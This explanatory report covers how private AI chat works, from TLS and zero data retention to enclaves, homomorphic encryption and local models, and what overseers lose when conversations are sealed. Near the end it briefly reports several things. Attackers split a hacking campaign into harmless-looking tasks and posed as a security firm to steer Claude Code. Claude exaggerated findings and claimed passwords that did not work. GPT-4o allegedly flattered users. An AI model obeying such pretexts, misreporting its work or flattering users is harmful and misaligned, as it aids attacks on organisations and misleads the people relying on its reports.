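# Verifying AI outputs when the conversation cannot be observed

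## Who can see a conversation with an AI system?

In a conversation with an AI chatbot, a person types prompts and a trained model produces answers. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. This usually happens in a data centre rather than on the person's own device. The company that operates the model there, the provider, receives every prompt and sends back every answer. The channel is the path that prompts and answers take between the person and the model. A party has visibility into the channel when it can read some or all of what passes through it.

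Providers can normally see the whole conversation. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek handle what people tell them, and found that the fine print reserves broad rights most users will never read about. In May 2026, however, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat, a mode of its assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta says that nobody but the user, not even Meta, can read conversations in this mode. OpenAI has said it is developing features to keep data private even from its own employees, with exceptions for cases such as threats to someone's life.

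A closed channel is one whose content only the user and the software running the model can read. It protects the user's privacy, but it also keeps the content from overseers, the other people who have a reason to check what the model said, such as the provider's safety staff, an auditor, a regulator, a court, or a researcher. Encrypting a conversation changes who can check an answer and what evidence they have, but it doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

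In a hypothetical case, a user opens a chat that the provider cannot read and asks how much of a drug she should take. The chatbot answers 500 milligrams, twice a day, and the next morning she shows her doctor a screenshot of that message. The doctor can judge the dose, but would also like to know what she told the chatbot about her weight, her kidneys and her other medicines. That part of the conversation may be gone, leaving only her memory of it. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, closing the app or locking the phone ends an Incognito session and removes its context.

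### The path of a prompt

Suppose first that she had asked an ordinary chatbot the same question. Her prompt starts as plaintext, or readable text, on her own screen, where anyone who controls the device can read it, whatever happens to it afterwards. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly notes that encryption between devices cannot guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone. A common example of someone with this control is an employer that manages a work laptop. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools among the ways other people gain access to chatbot conversations, but the article is a general warning and doesn't measure how often employers look.

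The prompt then travels through a home router or a café's Wi-Fi and on through an internet company's cables, protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. In a first step called the handshake, the user's device and the server agree on secret keys, and the server proves its identity, usually with a certificate. Both sides then split the traffic into records and protect each record with those keys. Under the current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), only the two endpoints should be able to see the data, and nobody should be able to modify it without detection, even an attacker who controls the whole network. TLS does not hide the length of the data, although the endpoints can add padding to obscure it. The café's Wi-Fi operator can therefore see that the user is connected to a chatbot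 service, when, and roughly how much text is moving, but not that she is asking about a drug.

The protection stops at the server, which is one of the two endpoints and may not belong to the provider. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company uses a service from Cloudflare, a network contractor, so that requests to its dedicated US and European addresses are decrypted inside the chosen region.

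Behind that point the prompt has to be plaintext again, because a model computes its answer from the words of the question. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a remote machine running a model needs the data unencrypted, however well the connection to it is encrypted. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Green thinks the best versions work only for very small models, of the sort a weak phone could run anyway. The provider's software also passes the text through classifiers, programs that sort it into categories such as harmful or harmless.

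By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most uses of its API, the interface through which other companies build its models into their own software. These logs may contain the prompts, the answers and the classifiers' results, and OpenAI may keep them longer where the law requires it. The stored logs are encrypted. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists a standard cipher for data on disk and TLS for data in transit. Disk encryption protects the logs from someone who steals the disk, but the provider can still read them unless somebody else holds the keys, an option OpenAI sells to business customers.

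Others, including police and courts, can gain access to conversations that the provider stores. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that prosecutors charged a woman in Florida after Anthropic's systems flagged her conversations with Claude for human review and the company contacted the police. The article also cites a Washington Post investigation that found chatbot logs used as evidence in at least a dozen court cases. In one US case, *US v. Heppner*, the judge held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude.

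The answer returns to the user the same way. It is plaintext on the provider's servers, ciphertext (the scrambled form) on the network, and plaintext again on her screen.

### Encryption designed for two people

Messaging companies found a way years ago to stop the platform that carries a message from reading it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a sender, a platform and a recipient. If the sender and the recipient each have only a TLS connection to the platform, the platform can read every message. With end-to-end encryption, the platform still carries the messages but cannot read them, because the sender's device scrambles each one so that only a secret key on the recipient's device can unscramble it.

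End-to-end encryption guarantees that outsiders can learn nothing about a message's content except its length, not even whether a particular word appears in it. As Knodel and colleagues note, it does not cover who writes to whom, or when. It also does not restrict the recipient, who can take a screenshot, paste the message into a public post or hand over the phone in a lawsuit.

End-to-end encryption assumes a person at each end, with their own device and key. When a user writes to a chatbot, the recipient is a model on the provider's hardware. If the provider's server counted as the second end, plain TLS would qualify as end-to-end encryption, and the term would no longer mean that the provider is excluded. Knodel and Fábrega (2025) observe in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* that AI features stretch the idea of an end, both in what counts as one and in where it is.

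Engineers have two practical ways to prevent the provider from reading a conversation. They can run the model on the user's own device, so the prompt never leaves it. This approach is limited on phones, which have little processing power, memory and battery to spare, and cheap phones have much less than expensive ones. Or they can move the second end of the conversation into an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a server whose memory the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Meta's Incognito Chat uses an enclave.

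Experts disagree about whether an enclave counts as end-to-end encryption. Knodel and Fábrega hold that enclaves fall short of the strict guarantee and do not suit services that promise end-to-end encryption. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, concede that Meta's design differs from classical end-to-end encryption because it depends on the chip, the code and an outside relay company all working as they should. They still call it the closest functional equivalent for a service that has to compute on a server. The disagreement is mostly about what companies may promise their users. It makes little difference to someone who wants to check an answer, because a working enclave keeps overseers out as thoroughly as classical encryption would.

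### Four arrangements compared

Businesses often buy zero data retention, an arrangement between the ordinary chatbot and the enclave. The provider's software reads the prompt to answer it, but the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer once the request is finished. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's personnel cannot review the content. This arrangement limits storage and staff access, but the provider's machines still handle plaintext, so the channel is not closed in the sense used above.

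The customer in such an arrangement is a company. If a pharmacy chain built a dosing assistant on OpenAI's models, the pharmacy could keep its own records of users' conversations even though OpenAI kept none. The promise also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. The computer that ran the model may store encrypted intermediate results from processing the prompt for up to 24 hours, to speed up later requests. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

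Providers disagree on whether their strongest models should be available without data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had begun requiring 30 days of data retention for business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic has since begun to relax this rule.

The table shows what each party can see by default, assuming the technology works as its makers describe and nobody has broken into the user's device.

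| Party | Ordinary chatbot | Zero data retention | Enclave | Model on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Everything, usually with a saved history | Everything the business customer's app displays | Everything while the session lasts | Everything |
| Employer | Chats on work accounts or managed devices | Often everything, if the employer is the customer and keeps records | What a managed device reveals | What a managed device reveals |
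| Network operator | Destination, timing and amount of data | Destination, timing and amount of data | Destination, timing and amount of data | Nothing, unless the model goes online |
| Provider | Prompts, answers and logs | Plaintext in its software during the request; no stored content afterwards, with exceptions | Encrypted traffic and the fact that a request arrived | Nothing, unless the app reports back |
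| Auditor or regulator | Logs, through the provider or a court | The customer's records, if it keeps any | The system's code and design, but no conversations | The model, if a copy is available; conversations only from the device |
| Third person shown the answer | What the user shows, with a saved history to compare | What the user shows, and perhaps the customer's record | What the user shows | What the user shows |

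The auditor's row needs explaining, because auditors can still examine a lot when the channel is closed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an outside audit of Meta's enclave system for WhatsApp before its launch. The audit found several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. An audit of this kind is good evidence about whether the channel is really closed, but it doesn't test whether the model inside gives correct drug doses.

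### Five things one may want to verify

When the doctor looks at the screenshot and asks "can I rely on this?", the question covers five separate matters:

1. whether the claim is true, so that 500 milligrams twice a day is a safe dose for this patient;
2. which model produced it;
3. whether anyone altered it on the way;
4. what the user asked;
5. how often the chatbot gets questions of this kind wrong.

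Encryption helps with the third and does not change the user's own view of the conversation. Its main drawback is that overseers lose the fourth and the fifth.

Truth is the easiest to check. The doctor can compare the dose with the drug's official prescribing information, and so can the user at home, regardless of who could read the chat.

Ordinary encryption does not show anyone which model is answering. A TLS certificate identifies a server, and the provider could put any model behind it. People who use an ordinary chatbot already take the provider's word for which model it runs. An enclave helps somewhat, because its hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which code it is running.

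TLS is designed to detect changes made in transit. If somebody on the café's network changed 500 to 5,000, the user's device would reject the record. With an enclave, the protection should extend past the provider's own front-end servers. But it ends at the user's screen, so it doesn't cover what the user then shows the doctor. A screenshot is easy to edit. Even a complete recording of the encrypted session wouldn't prove to the doctor what the AI wrote, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same keys and either could have fabricated the text.

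Only the user knows what she asked. A dose that is right for an adult of 80 kilograms can be wrong for one of 45, so the chatbot's answer may have been reasonable if she never mentioned her weight, but the same answer is an error if she did. With an ordinary chatbot, she could open the saved conversation at her doctor's surgery, and a court could ask the provider for its log after an injury. With Incognito Chat, as Christakis and Swire read the design, the provider has no record except that somebody made a request.

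No single user can measure a chatbot's error rate, whether or not the channel is closed. Suppose the chatbot gets one dose question in 200 wrong. Someone who asks ten such questions has a 95 percent chance of seeing no errors (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95) and will probably conclude that the chatbot is reliable. A reviewer with 10,000 randomly chosen dose questions and answers, and a pharmacist to mark them, would expect to find about 50 errors. That is enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.36 and 0.64 percent, and the reviewer might also notice that the errors cluster in doses for children. This kind of review requires logs, which a closed channel does not produce.

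Meta can read a conversation only when a user chooses to report it, which sends that exchange to the company in readable form. These reports are a poor basis for estimating an error rate because people report the answers that look wrong to them. The user in the example saw nothing odd about 500 milligrams, so she took the figure to her doctor instead of reporting it to Meta.

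## How can a conversation be hidden from the company that runs the model?

A provider can promise not to keep conversations. It can also run the model inside an enclave, where its own staff should be unable to read the conversations, or compute on text that stays encrypted. Alternatively, the user can run a model on her own computer. Each option protects the conversation better than the one before it, but encrypted computation is still very slow, and a home computer can only run fairly small models.

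### A promise not to keep data

Zero data retention barely affects speed or quality, because the provider runs the same model on the same machines and deletes the text afterwards. But nothing technical stops the provider from keeping the text, and a court can order it to. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs of all ChatGPT users, including deleted chats and chats from its API business, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews republished.

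Providers can also change their promises. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models. A customer who relies on a promise therefore has to watch for changes to the terms as well as breaches of them.

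Some smaller providers use enclaves to support their promise not to retain conversations. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) gives the example of Phala, which offers only enclave-based inference and uses the hardware's signed statements as evidence that it follows its zero-retention policy.

### How an enclave works

An ordinary server holds the prompt in memory as plaintext while it runs a model. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, this exposes the prompt to the server's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access to the machine. In an enclave, the processor encrypts that memory and blocks the rest of the system from accessing it.

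According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, debugging tools that would let an engineer watch or alter a running program do not work inside an enclave either. The hardware has to enforce these protections, because an administrator could use other software to switch off software protections.

Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips, so the protected area must cover both chips and the connection between them. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this. A typical system pairs it with an AMD or Intel processor that has its own enclave, and encrypts the data that passes between the two.

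The extra encryption slows the model down, though not by much for large models. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, May 2025) timed models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on an H100 GPU, with and without the protection. Checking the attestations added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, most of the delay came from moving data and instructions between the processor and the GPU. When the server handled 4 to 16 requests at once, which is typical of a chat service, the smallest model ran about 28.5 percent slower and the 8-billion model about 4.6 percent slower. Averaged over all the batch sizes tested, the protection cut the number of queries per second by 22 percent for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the largest. The effect is smaller for large models because they spend most of their time computing.

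The delays grew considerably at 32 or more simultaneous requests, so a provider that puts many users on each GPU to save money may see longer delays than these figures indicate. The test system was an unaudited prototype. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with closed-source code underneath, so its users would still have had to trust Microsoft.

Overhead also depends on the serving software. Tinfoil (2026) attributes much of the difference in overhead to whether NVIDIA has adapted that software for enclaves. NVIDIA has adapted TRT-LLM and SGLang but not vLLM, which Meta uses. In tests with SGLang, NVIDIA reports minimal overhead on its newer Blackwell chips. Both companies sell the technology, but their claims are consistent with the Stanford measurements for large models.

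### One request through Incognito Chat

Meta used its enclave system, Private Processing, for about a year to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording before extending it to whole conversations with Incognito Chat. Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how a request travels. Suppose the user from the earlier example types her question about the drug.

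Her phone first obtains an anonymous credential, a token which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. It also fetches a set of public keys from Fastly, an outside network company. Meta has Fastly distribute the keys so that Meta cannot give one user a unique key and recognise her by it.

The phone then connects through a relay that Fastly runs. The relay removes the phone's internet address and passes the encrypted request to Meta's gateway, which checks the token and picks an enclave. Fastly can see who is connecting but can't read the request, and Meta receives the request without learning who sent it. This arrangement, called Oblivious HTTP, makes it hard for an attacker, or for Meta, to steer a chosen person to a tampered-with server.

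At this point her phone has sent only the opening message of a TLS handshake, which contains a fresh random number. Her question is still on the phone. Software inside the enclave creates a new pair of keys and requests an attestation from the AMD processor. The processor signs a report that covers the random number, the enclave's new public key and a set of measurements. A measurement is a fingerprint of a piece of software, a short string of characters computed from the program's contents. Changing even one character of the program produces a different fingerprint.

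The phone checks the report before it sends anything else:

1. AMD's root key, which is built into the app, confirms that a genuine AMD chip signed the report.
2. The random number matches the one the phone sent, so the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
3. The public key in the report matches the key on the connection, so the phone is talking to this enclave and not to another machine that has borrowed its report.
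4. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) is at least as recent as the oldest version the app accepts.
5. The fingerprints appear in a public log.

Cloudflare keeps the log of enclave software. Whenever Meta releases a new version, it submits the software's fingerprint to Cloudflare, which records the time and signs the entry. The enclave sends these signatures along with its attestation, and the phone checks them and confirms that no entry has expired or appears on a list of withdrawn software. If Meta secretly installed a version that copied conversations, it would have to log the fingerprint where researchers could find it, or phones would not connect.

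Once the checks succeed, the phone and the enclave share a temporary key, which the phone uses to encrypt the question. Meta's other servers carry only ciphertext. The enclave decrypts the question and passes it to one or more models, which may run in other enclaves that have passed the same checks. Some may be classifiers that screen the input. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta's Muse Spark generated the answers at the launch in May 2026. The enclave encrypts the answer (500 milligrams, twice a day) and returns it to her phone.

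The enclave then discards the question and the answer. It has no database to write them to, and the software that runs the model discards its intermediate results along with the request. If she asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the whole conversation again, because Meta's servers don't store it. If the model needs current information, it can send a search engine a query that Meta says is not linked to her identity. Users can turn web search off.

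Meta also lists several limits. For some features, messages travel directly to the enclave after the first connection, and Meta may see the user's internet address. Cloudflare's log is a simple list without a Merkle tree, a cryptographic structure that would let outsiders prove that nobody had altered earlier entries. The H100 does not encrypt its main memory, or the links between GPUs when a model needs several of them. Meta considers both hard to tap because of how the chips are packaged and how fast the data moves. AMD does not promise protection against some side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as patterns of memory use.

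Researchers can ask for copies of the programs, but not of the models or the system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model). Meta logs only their fingerprints. An outsider can therefore learn that Meta has changed the model, but not how the change affects the answers.

### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that particular code is running on a particular kind of hardware. Even this depends on the chip measuring the code correctly and on nobody having stolen its signing key. Someone with a stolen key could sign a report about an enclave that does not exist.

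The code may still have serious bugs, and the phone will accept it anyway if its fingerprint is in the log. Somebody has to read the code to look for bugs, and must also be able to confirm that the code they read produces the fingerprint in the log. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not yet fully do this with Meta's system, although Meta had made progress.

The attestation also does not show whether the answer is true. The user would receive the same valid report if the answer gave a correct dose of 500 milligrams or a dangerous one of 5,000.

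Some attestations cover much less than their users might assume. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) checked a service offered through Venice, a company that resells access to models. The signatures were genuine, but the gateway assembled part of its code each time it started, so the attestation did not establish exactly what ran. The attestation report would not have shown whether an administrator could log in. The measurements also excluded the model and the software that served it, so they could not prove which model answered. Bednar still thought that the attestation gave users substantially more evidence than an ordinary service does.

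### Who offers enclaves

Apple announced the first large service of this type, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests too demanding for the user's device. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production version of the software to a log, devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log, and researchers can run a virtual copy of the system to test Apple's claims. Christakis and Swire consider Meta's design essentially the same.

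Confer, a chatbot with open-source software from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, became available in January 2026. It saves conversations, encrypted with a key that stays on the user's device, so users have a history, which Incognito Chat does not offer. In *Confer is an AI chatbot with end-to-end encryption*, Johannsen (2026) reported that sending more than 25 messages a day or using the better models costs 35 dollars a month. He could not find out which open models Confer runs.

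Proton's Lumo sounds similar, but according to Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, it decrypts messages on Proton's servers while it writes an answer and then stores an encrypted history that only the user can read. Users therefore have to trust Proton to keep their messages private during the conversation.

In September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added enclaves at no extra charge to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer a separate installation of its models. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report. It has also promised to publish the software that serves the models, so that auditors can check that the software doesn't log or leak data, but it had not done so at launch. Kerner could not establish whether the system verifies the enclave for each request or only at start-up. If it checks only at start-up, the customer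 has no recent evidence about the machine that handles a request weeks later.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference, which runs its models in enclaves for business customers. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that only a small group of companies has access and that OpenAI has not given a date for a wider launch. The project's head called the test a first step and said that OpenAI was preparing more computing capacity. Private Inference is the second part of a package. The first part, Private Safety Processing, checks requests for abuse without OpenAI storing them.

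### What auditors and attackers found

Meta commissioned two outside reviews before it launched Private Processing. The summary page for Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists twelve weeks of work and 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Meta fixed all eight high-severity issues before launch. In total, it resolved 16 issues completely and four partly, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed, with a written justification for each.

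Several of the serious flaws arose because the enclave used information that the attestation did not cover. It loaded some settings after the processor had fingerprinted the software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to bring in code that recorded every message. The phone would still have received a valid attestation. The enclave also accepted descriptions of the server's hardware without measuring them. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the descriptions when the enclave starts.

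The auditors also found that the system relied on the version number reported by a chip's own firmware to judge whether the chip had the latest security patches. Compromised firmware could falsify that number, so the app now checks it against a certificate signed by AMD. Attestations were also not tied to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely with his own server. Meta added the random number in the phone's opening message to prevent this.

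Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can support private AI features if the engineers are careful enough, and that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes as Meta. Meta's system had eight serious flaws despite the company's resources, which gives little reason to trust enclaves that no professional has examined.

NCC Group, another security company, spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summarising service, starting in late January 2025 and reporting in August (NCC Group, 2025). According to Christakis and Swire's summary, the reviewers read the source code and confirmed that the service keeps no messages. They also pointed out that a user's anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not combining their information. Both reviews ended about nine months before Meta announced Incognito Chat, so they are stronger evidence for the underlying system than for the chat feature.

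Other researchers have attacked the hardware. *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues that Christakis and Swire cite, describes breaking enclaves by placing a device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. This requires physical access to the server. Most criminals lack that access, but the provider, which an enclave is supposed to keep out, owns the building. Trail of Bits also warns that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. Meta responded by limiting which individual processors its system trusts and publishing their identities in an outside log. That should stop an outsider who has broken into his own chip, but it protects less well against an employee inside Meta's data centre.

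In November 2026, attackers broke into two smaller providers. HD Moore, a security researcher, had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. After his results came out, OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among providers, disconnected three companies. Miller identifies one as Phala. Phala had enclaves, but the attackers reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. They also got into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. An outside developer had already reported similar problems at Phala. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and after 11 November it sent none.

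At NEAR AI, the enclave was switched on and working, but the code inside it was flawed. NEAR had left an administrative function of its model-serving software without a password. A second bug, in NEAR's own software, let outside requests reach that function, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker ran malicious code there. The attestation could not have revealed the flaw to users, because it correctly identified the flawed software.

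The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of versions of this code since July and had noted the missing password in August, but it missed the two steps that made an attack possible. Separately, four volunteer reviews of Venice's encryption, including one by Miller, missed a weakness that would have let someone in control of Venice's servers read the answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software beneath these services, from 2025. Public code and attestations make checking possible, but checking well still takes people with time and skill.

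### Does an enclave count as end-to-end encryption?

In September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that secure messaging and AI remain in conflict despite enclaves. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about features that send the text to a company's server, whatever hardware protects it there.

Christakis and Swire had published their defence four months earlier. They argue that the meaning of end-to-end encryption depends on who counts as an end. They also think Incognito Chat offers a real gain in privacy over ordinary chatbots, whose providers can read everything and are restricted only by their terms of service.

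The two sides are mostly comparing enclaves with different things. When WhatsApp summarises a group chat, a server in Meta's data centre decrypts messages that previously only the members' phones could read. That weakens an existing guarantee, including for members who never asked for a summary, although a WhatsApp setting lets people block such uses. Questions to a chatbot never had that guarantee, so using an enclave for them doesn't weaken it. Meta also claims less in its white paper than the phrase suggests. It aims to preserve the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption, but says that its system rests on different technology with different security guarantees. Given the flaws that auditors and attackers have found, a separate name would describe the product more accurately.

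### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server's hardware, because the server never decrypts the question. To illustrate the idea, suppose a drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, and a user who weighs 45 kilograms wants a server to calculate her dose without learning her weight. She adds a secret number, 7,318, to her weight and sends the total, 7,363. The server multiplies it by 10 and returns 73,630. She subtracts 10 times her secret number, 73,180, and gets 450 milligrams.

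This trick fails when the server has to multiply two hidden numbers together. If she hides *a* as *a + r* and *b* as *b + s*, the server gets

(*a + r*)(*b + s*) = *ab + as + br + rs*.

To remove the last three terms, she would have to do most of the work herself. Fully homomorphic encryption uses more elaborate mathematics that lets the server add and multiply hidden numbers any number of times, and lets the user decrypt the final result with her key. Since any computation can be built from additions and multiplications, the server can in principle run a whole language model this way. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that fully homomorphic encryption was possible. *EncryptedLLM*, by de Castro, Escudero and colleagues, applies it to language models on GPUs. The user encrypts a query, the server runs the model on it, and the result stays encrypted.

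The difficulty with homomorphic encryption is the amount of computation it requires. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet mature enough for AI inference, and *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi) still calls it an emerging research area. However, on 30 November 2026 Belfort Labs, which grew out of the Belgian university KU Leuven, opened a homomorphically encrypted chatbot called Bel-0 to the public for three days. Bel-0 uses Meta's open model Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion parameters.

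Clubic, citing tests by WIRED, reports that Bel-0 generates about two words a second, compared with 140 for an ordinary model, and costs more than 600 times as much to run. A 300-word answer would take two and a half minutes instead of about two seconds. Bel-0 also does not retain earlier questions, and it often makes mistakes. When a journalist asked for lunch places in one part of Brooklyn, it listed restaurants all over New York.

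The public demonstration wasn't private either. Creating a user's keys takes about an hour, so Belfort gave everyone the same key and stored it on its own server, which meant it could read the conversations. The demonstration therefore shows that the computation works at this size, but not yet that people can use it to keep a secret. In 2025, Matthew Green thought the method was suitable only for very small models. He later called Bel-0 a major technical achievement but too early for practical use, according to Takvim's *Uçtan uca şifreli ilk yapay zeka sohbet botu*. Belfort plans to design its own chips and hopes to offer a cloud service by 2029 that is more efficient than running a model locally.

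Homomorphic encryption hides the question from the server, but even a fast version would not by itself prove that the server ran the model it was supposed to run.

### A model on the user's own computer

With a local model, the user doesn't have to trust a provider, a relay or a remote chip, because the question never leaves her machine. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people download a model and chat with it. Centrum.cz's *Vznikla AI, která dokáže odpovídat na otázky, aniž by je přečetla* recommends them to readers who need privacy now, but warns that more capable models need more memory than ordinary laptops have.

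A model's parameters have to fit in memory, and each normally takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte loses some accuracy but reduces this to about 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of many laptops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters would still take up 500 gigabytes.

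Even with enough memory, a home user can run only models whose parameters have been published, and companies that sell access to their best models usually keep those parameters secret. An enclave lets a company keep both its model and the user's question confidential, which helps to explain why providers are investing in enclaves.

For the small models that homomorphic encryption can handle today, running the model on a laptop is the better choice. Llama 3.1 already generates text at normal reading speed on a home computer. Someone with a private question can ask it there without sharing a key with Belfort, though they would still have to check any dose it gives them.

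## What can no longer be verified when the conversation cannot be read?

When a model runs locally or in a working enclave, the provider has no copy of the conversation, and several kinds of checking depend on that copy. Providers read chats to find bad answers and to catch people who spread an attack over many requests. Courts use chats to establish what a chatbot said, and researchers use them to learn what people ask. Messaging companies lost similar access when they encrypted private messages, and the number of child-abuse reports they file roughly measures how much they stopped seeing.

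### Finding bad answers in real use

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts to describe how hundreds of OpenAI contractors review users' ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

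A reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do. She then criticises several versions of the answer and scores each from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of Cox's investigation. She also sees an overview of the user's past chats, which can include personal circumstances and sometimes a location. An automatic filter first strips out names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, but OpenAI admits that the filter can miss identifying details, particularly in short conversations.

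The reviewers are trying to make ChatGPT flatter people less, use fewer emojis and stop talking as if it had a life of its own. Flattery has been a serious problem for OpenAI. Several lawsuits allege that an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to suicides by being too eager to agree with its users. A test with invented prompts can miss this kind of flattery, because it may only appear when a real person keeps returning to the same worry.

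Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats from users who have opted in, whereas OpenAI's setting is on by default for its consumer plans. Meta also used human reviewers before it introduced Incognito Chat. Four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that unredacted personal data turned up more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies, as Smith (2025) recounted in Fortune.

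This kind of review stops when the provider seals a chat, and so does training on the conversation. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to improve its model with public and licensed text, text written by other models, and exchanges that users choose to report. They also mention federated learning, in which each user's device computes a small update to the model and the company receives only the combined result. Meta does not say in its public documents whether it plans to use this. Christakis and Swire accept that some improvements will be slower and less precise, especially those that depend on seeing how people use the system.

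Meta can still study its ordinary chats, so how much it can no longer verify depends on which conversations people move to Incognito Chat. If they plan holidays in ordinary chats and ask about medicines in Incognito Chat, Meta can learn very little from its ordinary chats about how well its model answers questions about medicines.

### What reviewers could not tell anyway

Reading a conversation often doesn't reveal whether the answer is true. Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The article infers that at least one other team at OpenAI evaluates accuracy, but doesn't identify it.

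A reviewer who had seen the answer about the drug from the earlier example could tell that it addressed the question in a suitable tone. She might notice an absurd dose, such as 5,000 milligrams, but she would probably miss the error if the chatbot wrote 500 and the right dose for this patient was 250. To catch it, she would need to know the drug and how well the patient's kidneys worked, which the patient may never have mentioned. The chat also wouldn't show whether the patient took the tablets or how the patient felt afterwards.

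If OpenAI hired a pharmacist to mark the model's answers, he could do so equally well with questions he made up himself. Logs would give him a sample of what people ask, in their own words and with their own omissions. Without logs, he could still measure how often the model gets his questions wrong, but he couldn't tell how closely his questions resemble the ones people ask.

### Patterns across many conversations

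Some misuse is hard to recognise in a single conversation. In November 2025 Anthropic published a threat report on a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. They divided the work into small technical tasks that looked harmless one at a time, and told the model it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences.

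Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing how far it went, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the targets. It also saw in the traffic that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's account with the traffic.

An investigator would struggle to link separate requests in Meta's sealed chats. The software in the enclave can refuse a request and, according to Christakis and Swire, temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get round the safety rules. But with no stored requests and no senders' names, nobody can connect a harmless-looking question on Tuesday with another on Thursday. A provider could design an enclave that remembers more or sends out a short warning, but it would then have to decide how much the warning may reveal.

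### Establishing what the model said

The 2025 court order described above, which made OpenAI preserve its logs, arose from a copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. The Times wants users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces its articles for real readers. OpenAI objected that it would have to hand private data to the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants. If OpenAI had already introduced its planned client-side encryption, which scrambles messages on the user's device, it would have had no readable logs to hand over.

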